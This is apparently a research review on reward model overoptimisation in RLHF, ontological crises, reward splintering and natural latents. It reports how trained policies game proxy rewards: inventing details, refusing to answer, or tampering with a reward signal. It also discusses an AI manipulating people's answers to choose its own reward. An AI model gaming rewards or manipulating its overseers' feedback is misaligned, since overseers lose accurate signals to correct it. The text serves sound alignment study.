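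Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. The researchers tried only two policy sizes. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

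In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early, in that the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

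### Newer reward models

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and a policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The formula has this form because the expected best of N draws from a bell curve grows roughly as √(2 ln N). With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, so doubling the data raises it by only about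 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and found the best gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to show which fits better. The results for the larger proxies favoured the square root.

The proof assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent, so comparisons provide no information about responses they did not include. But people use reward models because they generalise to such responses, and the formula represents this generalisation only through p. The good fit therefore supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

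In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies using models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, a KL penalty and two larger gold models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty, but the only support for that explanation is a few extra runs with other penalty strengths.

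The researchers' most useful result for judging held-out accuracy comes from two reward models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, that both scored 79.8% on held-out pairs. They tested the trained policies on ordinary factual questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as invented laws and towns.

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
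|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The policies already invented details before this training, and training against the Qwen-based reward model made them invent somewhat more. Training against the Llama-based one made them invent much less, but mainly because they stopped answering and explained how to look things up instead. Both reward models made the policies less accurate, in nearly opposite ways, and this difference could not be predicted from their held-out accuracy, which was identical.

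Training reward models on more comparisons narrowed the gap between proxy and gold gains. When the researchers picked the best of 64 responses, 42% of the proxy gain had no matching gold gain for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, compared with 17% for those trained on 80,000.

Some new reward model designs are reported to resist overoptimisation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) attribute overoptimisation to reward models extrapolating wrongly beyond their training data. They compute the score from a small number of active features, model the uncertainty in those features, and report that this substantially reduces overoptimisation. *APLOT* (2025) reports a gold score that keeps rising across all KL divergences tested in best-of-n sampling. This is encouraging, but the score may still peak at a larger n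 than those tested.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Developers can collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model with them and continue optimising the policy. Responses that the old reward model overrated then appear in the new data, where people can rank them lower. This is a strong reply to the argument about regret, because the new data covers the kinds of responses the policy now produces.

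The curve for reinforcement learning can be used to roughly predict the benefit of retraining the reward model. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that its final gold score is b · d · ln k higher than with one round. Using two rounds instead of one adds 0.69bd, a third adds another 0.41bd, and a fourth adds 0.29bd. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. Retraining does not reduce the part of the gap that comes from ordinary noise.

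Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the reward model over four rounds, using small models and a gold reward model in place of human judges. In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation always remained.

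Policies trained from an overoptimised predecessor often failed to recover, even with a better reward model, so restarting from the original policy each round was most reliable.

The reward model may also need frequent retraining. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update realigned a proxy that had learned only from an expert model's numerical scores, but the policy overoptimised against it again within 200 training steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was less prone to overoptimisation.

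Another option is to check some responses during training. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score for a random sample of responses, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated a response by too much. Judges preferred the trained policy's responses to the original policy's 66.6% of the time when no responses were checked, and 71.4% of the time when 20% were checked. Checking 2% with penalties ten times as large raised the rate only to 67.2%.

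In all these experiments, a gold or expert model can score anything the policy writes, and its scores count as correct. People can't score everything a policy writes, and their scores can be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can differ from what people actually want, a second source of overoptimisation that their setup leaves out. Their example is the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the ball.

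Suppose a policy starts writing proofs with a well-hidden gap. Judges notice the gap in 30% of comparisons and otherwise prefer the flawed proof because it is tidier. A reward model retrained to fit their choices scores the flawed proof higher than a sound one by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would make the estimate of that difference more precise but would not remove the error. Retraining on new comparisons makes the reward model agree with the judges again, so it restores accuracy only to the extent that the judges are right. Further optimisation may also lead the policy towards outputs that judges find even harder to assess.

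### Rewards read from internal features

When people struggle to judge an output, a network's internal representation of it might still contain the information needed to judge it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this idea to reduce false claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to label claims as supported or false, and the researchers fitted probes to Gemma's activations to predict those labels. The probes take the place of a reward model in training, though they learned from Gemini's labels instead of human comparisons.

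When a probe flags a claim as probably false, the policy decides in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes then estimate whether a retraction or correction resolved the error. Reinforcement learning trains the policy using a reward that combines these estimates with ratings for legibility and relevance. The policy starts as a copy of Gemma and changes during training, but the reward probes read the activations of the original, frozen Gemma as it processes the policy's text.

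The full system, which monitors every answer with probes and chooses the best of 32 attempted corrections, made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims on its own. Another 13 came from fixing or retracting claims, and 35 came from inserting those corrections into the answer, which made the rest of it more accurate. Gemma without reinforcement learning made roughly 31% fewer false claims with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so much of the benefit didn't require that training.

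Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Gemini also graded the final results, so the system gets credit for any mistake that Gemini makes consistently, although the researchers checked many labels by hand.

The reward probes read a frozen network, so the policy can raise the reward only by writing different text. The reward is p · h(y), where p is the probe's direction and h(y) is the network's representation of the text y. If the probe read the policy's own activations instead, h would also depend on the weights being trained, and the reward could rise because the network encoded the same text differently.

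For example, suppose 30% of a policy's claims are false, and the probe outputs 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones, so the average reward is 0.7. If the probe reads a frozen network's activations, the policy can raise the reward only by making fewer false claims or by phrasing them in a way that misleads the network. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, training could instead shift the activations for false claims along p until the probe outputs 1 for them too. The average reward would then rise to 1 with 30% of the claims still false, and the probe would no longer measure truth.

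The strength of this pressure depends on the training method. Passing gradients through the probe pushes the weights directly towards such a change. Standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a plain number and reinforces the text that earned it, so the pressure is less direct. Each update can still alter the activations, though, and p need not keep its original meaning.

Ordinary RLHF avoids this danger because the reward model is a separate network whose weights don't change while the policy trains. The policy can still overoptimise against a frozen network, as it can against any reward model. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this within 360 training steps, but accept that it might happen with more. In a single run, the reward probes chose corrections about as well from the trained policy's activations as from the frozen model's. This suggests that training had not changed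 the relevant representation much, but changing it had never earned the policy any reward.

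## What happens to a goal when its world-model is replaced

A reward model that overrates confident answers gives them the wrong scores, but correct scores still exist. Replacing the world-model can leave the goal undefined, so that there is no longer a correct score for the reward model to get wrong.

When an agent's world-model is replaced, a goal that refers to things in the old model can no longer be applied directly. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. The agent's utility function U assigns a number to each state in the old model's set of states, O₀, so it is undefined on the new model's set, O₁. Suppose an agent that uses a classical physics model has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its utility function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly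 defined objects, and the model may not refer to them at all. The agent then has no way to rank outcomes, even though its new model predicts the world better.

### Goals over sensory input

An agent avoids the crisis if its goal refers only to its sensory input, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes causes them. De Blanc's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, which tries to maximise the numbers arriving in its reward channel. Similarly, the goal "keep the thermometer reading at 20 degrees" would keep its meaning whatever theory of physics the agent adopted.

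The drawback is that the agent could also achieve this goal by warming the thermometer, so De Blanc rejects the approach. People who build agents care about changes in the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

A text-based reward model's score also never becomes undefined. Its vocabulary is fixed, so it can score any response, including one that describes an outcome in terms no annotator has ever heard. But the score can stop measuring what people meant without the score itself showing any sign of it.

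### Translating a goal through a map

De Blanc wants to keep goals about the world and translate them. His method builds a map φ from new states to old ones and gives each new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to:

U_new(s) = U(φ(s)).

The map is stochastic, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. The new state's utility is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by the probabilities in φ. Lang and Forré also study translations between ontologies, specifically linear maps between lists of feature strengths.

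To choose φ, de Blanc looks only at the structure of the two models and ignores the names of the states. If the models are identical apart from those names, φ should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. He adds a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and chooses the two maps together so that each model can simulate the other. This involves two requirements:

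- **Actions.** Start from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back. The answer should match the new model's own prediction. If T₀ and T₁ hold each model's probabilities of moving between states, φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁ for every action, and φT₁φ⁻¹ should be close to T₀.
- **Sensors.** A state and its translation should predict the same sensory readings. If A₀ and A₁ hold the probabilities of each reading, A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

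De Blanc measures closeness with the KL divergence, summed over the columns of each matrix, and looks for the maps that minimise the total:

Σ over actions [KL(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + KL(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹)] + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

U appears nowhere in this formula. The same φ translates every goal, whatever the reason for having it.

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

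A simple hill-climbing program searched for the two maps from random starting points. It found several local optima, and the first four rows of this table show the map from the best of ten runs. The last two rows show two different goals translated with that map.

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
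| Probability of old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was the third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The goal "right end" carries over intact because the sensors mark the ends of the corridor. Only old cell 4 predicts the reading "right end", so matching new cell 5 with anything else would increase the total. Old cells 2 and 3 produce the same reading, so only the movements can determine the match in the middle of the corridor.

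De Blanc tries no other goal. The last row is a further calculation with his published matrix, for an agent whose goal was to stand in the third cell. The fourth cell now has a utility of 1 and the middle cell only 0.496. Although nobody edited its goal, the agent now most values the cell three steps from the left end instead of the one two steps away.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the third cell. In the old corridor, that cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, these are different cells, and φ selects the one that is one step from the right end. That would be correct if the agent had to be next to a socket on the right-hand wall, and wrong if it had to guard a door two steps from the left. The utility function contained only a 1 for the third cell and a 0 for the others, so no calculation from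 it could show which reason applied.

Even the right end had a second description, as the fourth cell from the left. De Blanc mentions that the agent might stand one step from the new right end, but he considers this a stretch, and most people would probably agree. His map gives the intuitive answer here because the feature that matters to people happens to be one the sensors detect.

The match is also looser than he suggests, because the old model has no separate state for the extra cell. Translating an end cell into the other model and back nearly recovers it, as he says of states in general, but the middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. The match also produces wrong predictions. An agent that moves right from the middle cell always reaches the fourth, but multiplying out his matrices gives the fourth cell a probability of about 36% and the right end about 50%.

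De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and doesn't apply if the agent's sensors change. He also suggests viewing the agent as having a single model with utilities for only some of its states, from which it must generalise to the rest. An ontological crisis would then resemble reward modelling, where people judge some cases and the model has to extend their judgements to others.

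### Splintering and extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman developed a vocabulary for cases like the third cell, where descriptions that always went together come apart. Their primer with two co-authors, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, uses four terms:

- Model splintering happens when features or concepts that were valid in one world-model break down in the next.
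- Value splintering, or reward splintering, happens when this makes a value, goal or reward function invalid.
- Concept extrapolation extends a concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.
- Value extrapolation is concept extrapolation applied to a value, a goal or a reward function.

Their example of a splintered concept is death. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to measure and went along with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then medicine advanced, and a person whose heart had stopped could be walking around the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing multiple deaths. Most definitions now refer to brain death, and technology for repairing brains would force another change.

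*Reward splintering for AI design* applies the idea to happiness, which it treats as a label for a bundle of correlated features. Happy people tend to feel content, smile, say they are happy and have certain chemicals in their brains. They are also living beings with a continuous identity, which people leave unstated because it has always been true. These features don't have to occur together. Someone with frozen facial muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" forever. Someone who can't form new memories is a harder case, because people may disagree about whether happiness needs continuity.

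A psychologist can draw the boundary of happiness wherever it gives the most useful description, but the choice matters more when happiness is an AI's goal. If the boundary excludes people who can't form new memories, the AI is free to sacrifice their happiness for something else. As in the corridor example, the best grouping for making predictions can be the wrong one for defining a goal.

Some old concepts have one clear successor and others have several or none. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that the concept of energy survived relativity in a changed but recognisable form. The everyday concept of temperature has two successors, the quantity in physics and the experience of feeling hot or cold. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in modern physics. He thinks physics may be a misleadingly easy case,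 because its underlying laws turned out to be simple and the older concepts were approximations to them. Human values may have no simple core for old concepts to approximate.

Armstrong counts everything from a car in a new colour to a complete change of ontology as splintering, but these cases can need different safeguards. Suppose a classifier has seen only black cats and white dogs, and calls a white cat a dog. Its inputs have changed while its features have stayed the same, and more varied training pictures would solve the problem. By contrast, an AI that starts tracking a new feature can discover an ambiguity in data it already had. Developers could guard against this kind of splintering only by watching how the AI's model changes.

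### How an AI could detect splintering

In the main example of *Reward splintering for AI design*, people click to record whether they are happy with their interaction with an AI, and the AI gets its reward from the clicks. It later starts to track smiles as well, goes back over its training data and finds that smiles and clicks almost always coincided. Either could be what it should increase, but the choice makes no difference as long as they coincide. The reward splinters only once the AI meets people who smile and leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random.

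To detect this, the AI keeps several candidate reward functions and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the labelled data. It then compares how well it could do on each candidate separately with how well a single policy could do on all of them together:

divergence = Σ wᵢ · V(Rᵢ) − V(Σ wᵢRᵢ).

Here wᵢ is the weight of candidate Rᵢ, and V(R) is the highest expected reward that any policy could earn if R were the true reward. Suppose clicks and smiles each have a weight of one half, and the AI has three policies to choose from:

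| Policy | Clicks | Smiles | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pester people to fill in the survey | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Entertain people and forget the survey | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Do some of each | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The best policy for each candidate reward alone earns 1, and the best compromise earns 0.7, so the divergence is 0.3. If one policy earned 1 on both, the divergence would be zero and the AI could ignore the ambiguity. When the divergence exceeds a threshold the developers set, the AI treats the reward as splintered.

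Splintering can have other causes. An AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker might learn from separate cases to enforce the law and to make people happy, then meet a case where the two conflict. An AI's power can also separate features, because a powerful AI could change the law to make it easier to enforce, while a weak one takes the law as given. Learning more doesn't always increase the ambiguity, though. The AI with two jobs might notice that its programmers approve of both law enforcement and happiness, and use their approval to decide cases where the two conflict.

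### Caution and questions

An AI that detects splintering can ask for advice or act cautiously by choosing a policy that does reasonably well on every plausible candidate, as the compromise in the table does. Armstrong argues that caution often works because human values tend to have diminishing returns. For example, nobody knows how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most people would reject both a world without art and a world without people.

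Caution fails when candidates are direct opposites. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, pointed out that the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a new record length almost every day. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might want it high forever, or only until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that. Both candidates fit everything the person has done so far. After that point, averaging them with equal weight gives zero, so the AI would stop caring about the balance.

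Armstrong replied that nothing in the evidence supports the reversal, and that people would reject it if asked how their values should behave. He would judge candidates by several criteria, including simplicity and the absence of arbitrary reversals. Filan kept asking how a programmer would define an arbitrary reversal, and Armstrong admitted he had not formulated this clearly. His reply is convincing as a description of human values, but it means the cautious AI needs a lot of information about those values before it starts averaging.

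*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a more direct approach, in which an AI should ask about the cases that best separate the candidates that fit well but are hard to satisfy together. In the example, it could ask people to judge an interaction in which someone smiled but left without clicking. It would learn nothing from asking about someone who smiled and clicked.

This stops working if the AI can predict how people will answer. If one way of asking would lead people to endorse clicks and another would lead them to endorse smiles, the AI could choose its own reward by choosing the question. People could train the AI to prefer honest questions by labelling examples as honest or manipulative, but a sufficiently capable AI might find honest-looking questions that lead to either answer. *Reward splintering for AI design* accepts that people would then have nothing left to teach the AI,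 and that it would have to extend their values by its own judgement, perhaps with some extra caution at the end.

Armstrong told AXRP that asking people is a stopgap for current systems. He thinks it is harder to make sure that the AI considers the right extrapolation in the first place. If an AI trained on videos of happy people is unsure whether to produce more such videos or to make real people happy, most of the problem is solved, because a person can easily tell it which to do. But if the AI has considered only producing videos, it has no reason to ask.

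Unlabelled data can help produce candidate features. Armstrong describes a set of images that each show a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could rely on any curve of either digit. If the AI is then given unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ, which makes them the useful candidates. Images that join half of one digit to half of another would produce different candidates.

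*CoinRun* (2023) tested this approach on the platform game where agents had learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. After ordinary training, an agent using the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) kept learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, but got no reward information from them. It had one bit of information with which to choose between two candidate rewards. In a situation where the standard agent got stuck, the ACE agent went back for the coin. A "prudent" version maximised the average of both candidates without using that bit. The result supports Armstrong's claim that choosing takes little information once the right candidate is available. It is much weaker evidence about happiness, where the candidates are far less clear than a coin and the end of a level.

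### When the natural extension is wrong

All of these methods favour simple candidates, but a simple candidate can be wrong. For example, a robot might sort red cubes from blue eggs in a factory where the manager keeps one of each in a display case for visitors. The simplest extension of the robot's reward covers every red cube, so the robot would sort the displayed cube with the rest. The correct reward excludes the display items, an exception that looks arbitrary unless the robot knows about visitors.

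The divergence test might not help. It compares only the candidates the AI has, and a complexity penalty gives little weight to "sort every red cube except that one". Lowering the penalty would admit that exception along with many others that nobody wants, including the reversed bank balance. The robot needs to represent that the cube is on display and have some reason to think this matters.

A more basic dispute concerns what asking for clarification achieves. In an online discussion, *fragility of value vs llms*, one participant argues that the problem could be solved in principle if part of the reward system asked a person which interpretation is right whenever a new ontology leaves the old reward signals underspecified. A sceptic answers that the best way to generalise depends on what the AI is trying to do, since helping people and convincing them call for different generalisations.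 On this view, research on robustness can help an AI that already tries to follow human wishes, but it can't define what following them means.

The two sides also disagree about how much commercial pressure would help. One side argues that companies have a reason to develop systems that ask good questions, because a general assistant that buys furniture has to ask about its user's taste in sofas. The other side replies that developers could list such preferences in advance, and that it is harder for a system to recognise unprompted that a distinction matters, explain the options and interpret the answer. Today's shopping sites present the choices people care about because people designed them. A system that made most decisions without people would lose that help.

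The sceptic is right that asking works only if the AI treats the answer as authoritative, and none of the proposals above includes a way to build such an AI. This problem matters less for a frozen reward model, which doesn't act on its own. Its developers can send ambiguous cases to annotators and retrain it on the answers, but they have to recognise which cases are ambiguous, and the annotators have to understand them.

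### Extending a robot's reward to new objects

In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) built a working system that extends a learned reward to unfamiliar objects. The system learns its reward function from demonstrations instead of comparisons, so the function is not a reward model in the sense used for language models, but it has to generalise in a similar way. For example, a robot that has seen someone pack a paintbrush for an art class should also pack modelling clay, but its reward function might refer only to paintbrushes.

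GIFT works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o receives descriptions of the movements a person preferred and of default movements in the same scenes. It infers what the person wanted, such as to pack art supplies.
2. When new objects appear, GPT-4o uses this intent to match each one with an object from training or to label it a "distractor". Modelling clay becomes a paintbrush, and a toothbrush becomes a distractor.
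3. The robot scores its possible movements with the original reward function, as if the new objects were the old ones.

If f is the matching step and R the learned reward, the score for a new movement ξ is R(f(ξ)). De Blanc's translation has the same form: it maps each new state to old ones and applies the old utility function to the result. De Blanc chooses his map by how well each model simulates the other, while GIFT chooses its map by what the person seems to have wanted, which is the information missing in the case of the third cell. Clay counts as a paintbrush under the intent "pack art supplies", but not under "set aside painting supplies".

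Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects in total, using different objects for training and testing. The robot had to keep liquids away from water-sensitive things, sweep paper items away from a spill, pack a backpack and put things in a drawer. The last two tasks each had two versions with different intents, such as storing valuables or storing electronics. The researchers compared GIFT with matching by appearance, by the similarity of verbal descriptions, and by GPT-4o without an inferred intent.

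The main measure was how often the translated reward picked the movement in a pair that the person would prefer, averaged over 250 pairs per scene. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two. Among the other methods, matching by description treated a toothbrush as a paintbrush because of its name, and matching by appearance did the same with a broomstick because of its shape. On a real robot arm, with intents inferred from real demonstrations, GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone.

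These results show that an inferred purpose can guide a translation better than surface similarity. However, the simulated preferences came from a known reward function, so nobody had to decide an ambiguous case. The robot's world-model also stayed the same, apart from some unfamiliar objects that GPT-4o's training had already covered. The tests included nothing like an agent whose goal refers to atoms when its new physics has none.

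Amin and colleagues also prove that matching can't distort the reward by much if each new state is similar enough to its match and the reward varies smoothly with similarity. But the proof compares the translated score with the score the learned reward would have given the new state directly. They built GIFT because those direct scores can be arbitrary, so staying close to them is little reassurance. The similarity also depends on the inferred intent, which GPT-4o sometimes makes too broad or too narrow.

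GIFT doesn't yet estimate its own confidence, decline to answer or ask the user. In its published prompts, it requests three possible intents in order of likelihood, then passes them all to the step that matches objects. It therefore has the candidates it would need to test for splintering, but it doesn't run that test.

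## When a concept survives a change of world-model

De Blanc's method and GIFT both translate a goal by matching new things with old ones, which works only if a good match exists. Energy had one when physics changed, and the ancient element of fire did not. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have tried to work out in advance which concepts will have one. They build on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth stated in a passage quoted on *Natural Abstraction*, a topic page of the online forum LessWrong. It combines three claims:

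1. The world has low-dimensional summaries. For most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its temperature and pressure predict most of its effects on its surroundings.
2. Many different kinds of learner find approximately the same summaries.
3. The high-level concepts people use are mostly summaries of this kind.

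Any of these could be true without the next. There might be several equally good ways to summarise the world, so two learners could settle on different ones. Or every capable learner might form concepts of electrons and trees, but few non-human learners might need a concept of fairness, because it depends so heavily on human instincts and history. Charlie Steiner, one of the critics listed on the topic page, thinks there are too many natural abstractions. If he is right, an AI could have the intended concept along with many similar ones, and the training data would still have to distinguish it from them.

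### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions under which a concept is certain to have a counterpart in another world-model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same environment with probabilities and agree on the probabilities of two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be two distant parts of the world. Alice and Bob may explain them with entirely different latent variables. Alice wants to know when Bob's latent variable is sure to determine hers, whichever one he uses.

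Two conditions matter for a latent variable Λ:

- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone: H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where the entropy H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

A natural latent meets both conditions. For example, in a gas that has settled to an even temperature, either of two well-separated parts is enough to determine the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one part provide almost no information about those in the other.

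The main theorem assumes that the two agents agree on the observables and that both latent variables satisfy mediation. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her latent variable also satisfies redundancy.

Redundancy is sufficient for Bob's latent variable to determine Alice's. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Bob's variable. By redundancy, Alice can work out her variable from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Alice's variable has just one possible value for each value of Bob's.

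Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, so Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, which means X₁ must determine her latent variable. By the same argument, X₂ must determine it too.

This second half of the proof also shows that the guarantee doesn't require Bob to have a concept of temperature. He could store half the raw data, and Alice's concept would still count as translatable because someone could calculate the temperature from that data.

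### A biased coin

Suppose Alice and Bob watch 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, meaning its probability of landing heads. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy fails for single flips, because one flip reveals little about the bias. Redundancy nearly holds if X₁ is the first 500 flips and X₂ is the last 500. For a roughly fair coin, the share of heads in 500 flips has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 0.022, so each half gives the bias to within about 2 percentage points. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent between the two halves. Wentworth and Lorell divide the rolls of a biased die in the same way.

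For approximate cases, they prove a limit on how much of Alice's latent variable Bob's can leave undetermined:

H(Alice's | Bob's) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Here ε_med measures how far Bob's latent variable falls short of mediation, and ε_red is the larger of the two uncertainties about Alice's latent variable that remain when only one observable is known.

No finite number of flips determines the bias exactly, so suppose Alice records only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 it falls in. If every bias is equally likely, her record contains 3.3 bits of information. Half of the flips leave about 0.4 of those bits undetermined, because some biases lie close to a border between two tenths. If Bob's latent variable mediates exactly, it leaves at most about 0.9 of them undetermined.

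Wentworth and Lorell give a cleaner example. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and records which side came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her result, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 0.12 bits.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, but people usually adopt a new world-model because it predicts something better. Wentworth and Lorell therefore apply the theorem only to the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly. Newton's and Einstein's theories, for example, give nearly the same predictions for a thrown ball. But de Blanc's two corridor models give different numbers of steps from one end to the other, so the theorem doesn't cover a change between them if those steps are among the observables.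 The predictions also have to match exactly, although the theorem's other two conditions allow for error. One critical post on the topic page is titled "Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures".

A second difficulty is that the errors the theorem allows are averages. Suppose one in 1,000 normal-looking pictures from the SmartVault's camera conceals a theft. A normal picture then leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is safe, so by this measure the picture almost determines the answer. But a system that searches for actions whose results look good could still find the rare cases where the picture is wrong.

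A translation can also exist without anything using it. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that latents are translatable in principle, and say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Similarly, accuracy could be perfectly recoverable from a reward model's representation even if the model's read-out relied on tone.

### Do networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite similarities between neural networks as empirical evidence that real learners find the same summaries. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different architectures, goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models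 on captioned images, counting how many of each item's nearest neighbours were the same in both models' representations. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why representations converge: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world, in which certain learners represent two observations as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance. The proof requires every kind of observation to preserve all the information about the underlying events. They give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as a counterexample, because it is easy to write but hard to show in a picture. Many things people value are similarly abstract.

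The similarity between language and vision models was also modest. Their score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated representations of 1,024 items.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. On some measures, networks with wider layers look more similar even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report only the most similar pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, then counted only similarity above what 95% of the shuffles produced. They tested 204 pairs of models and calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

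| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close together | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

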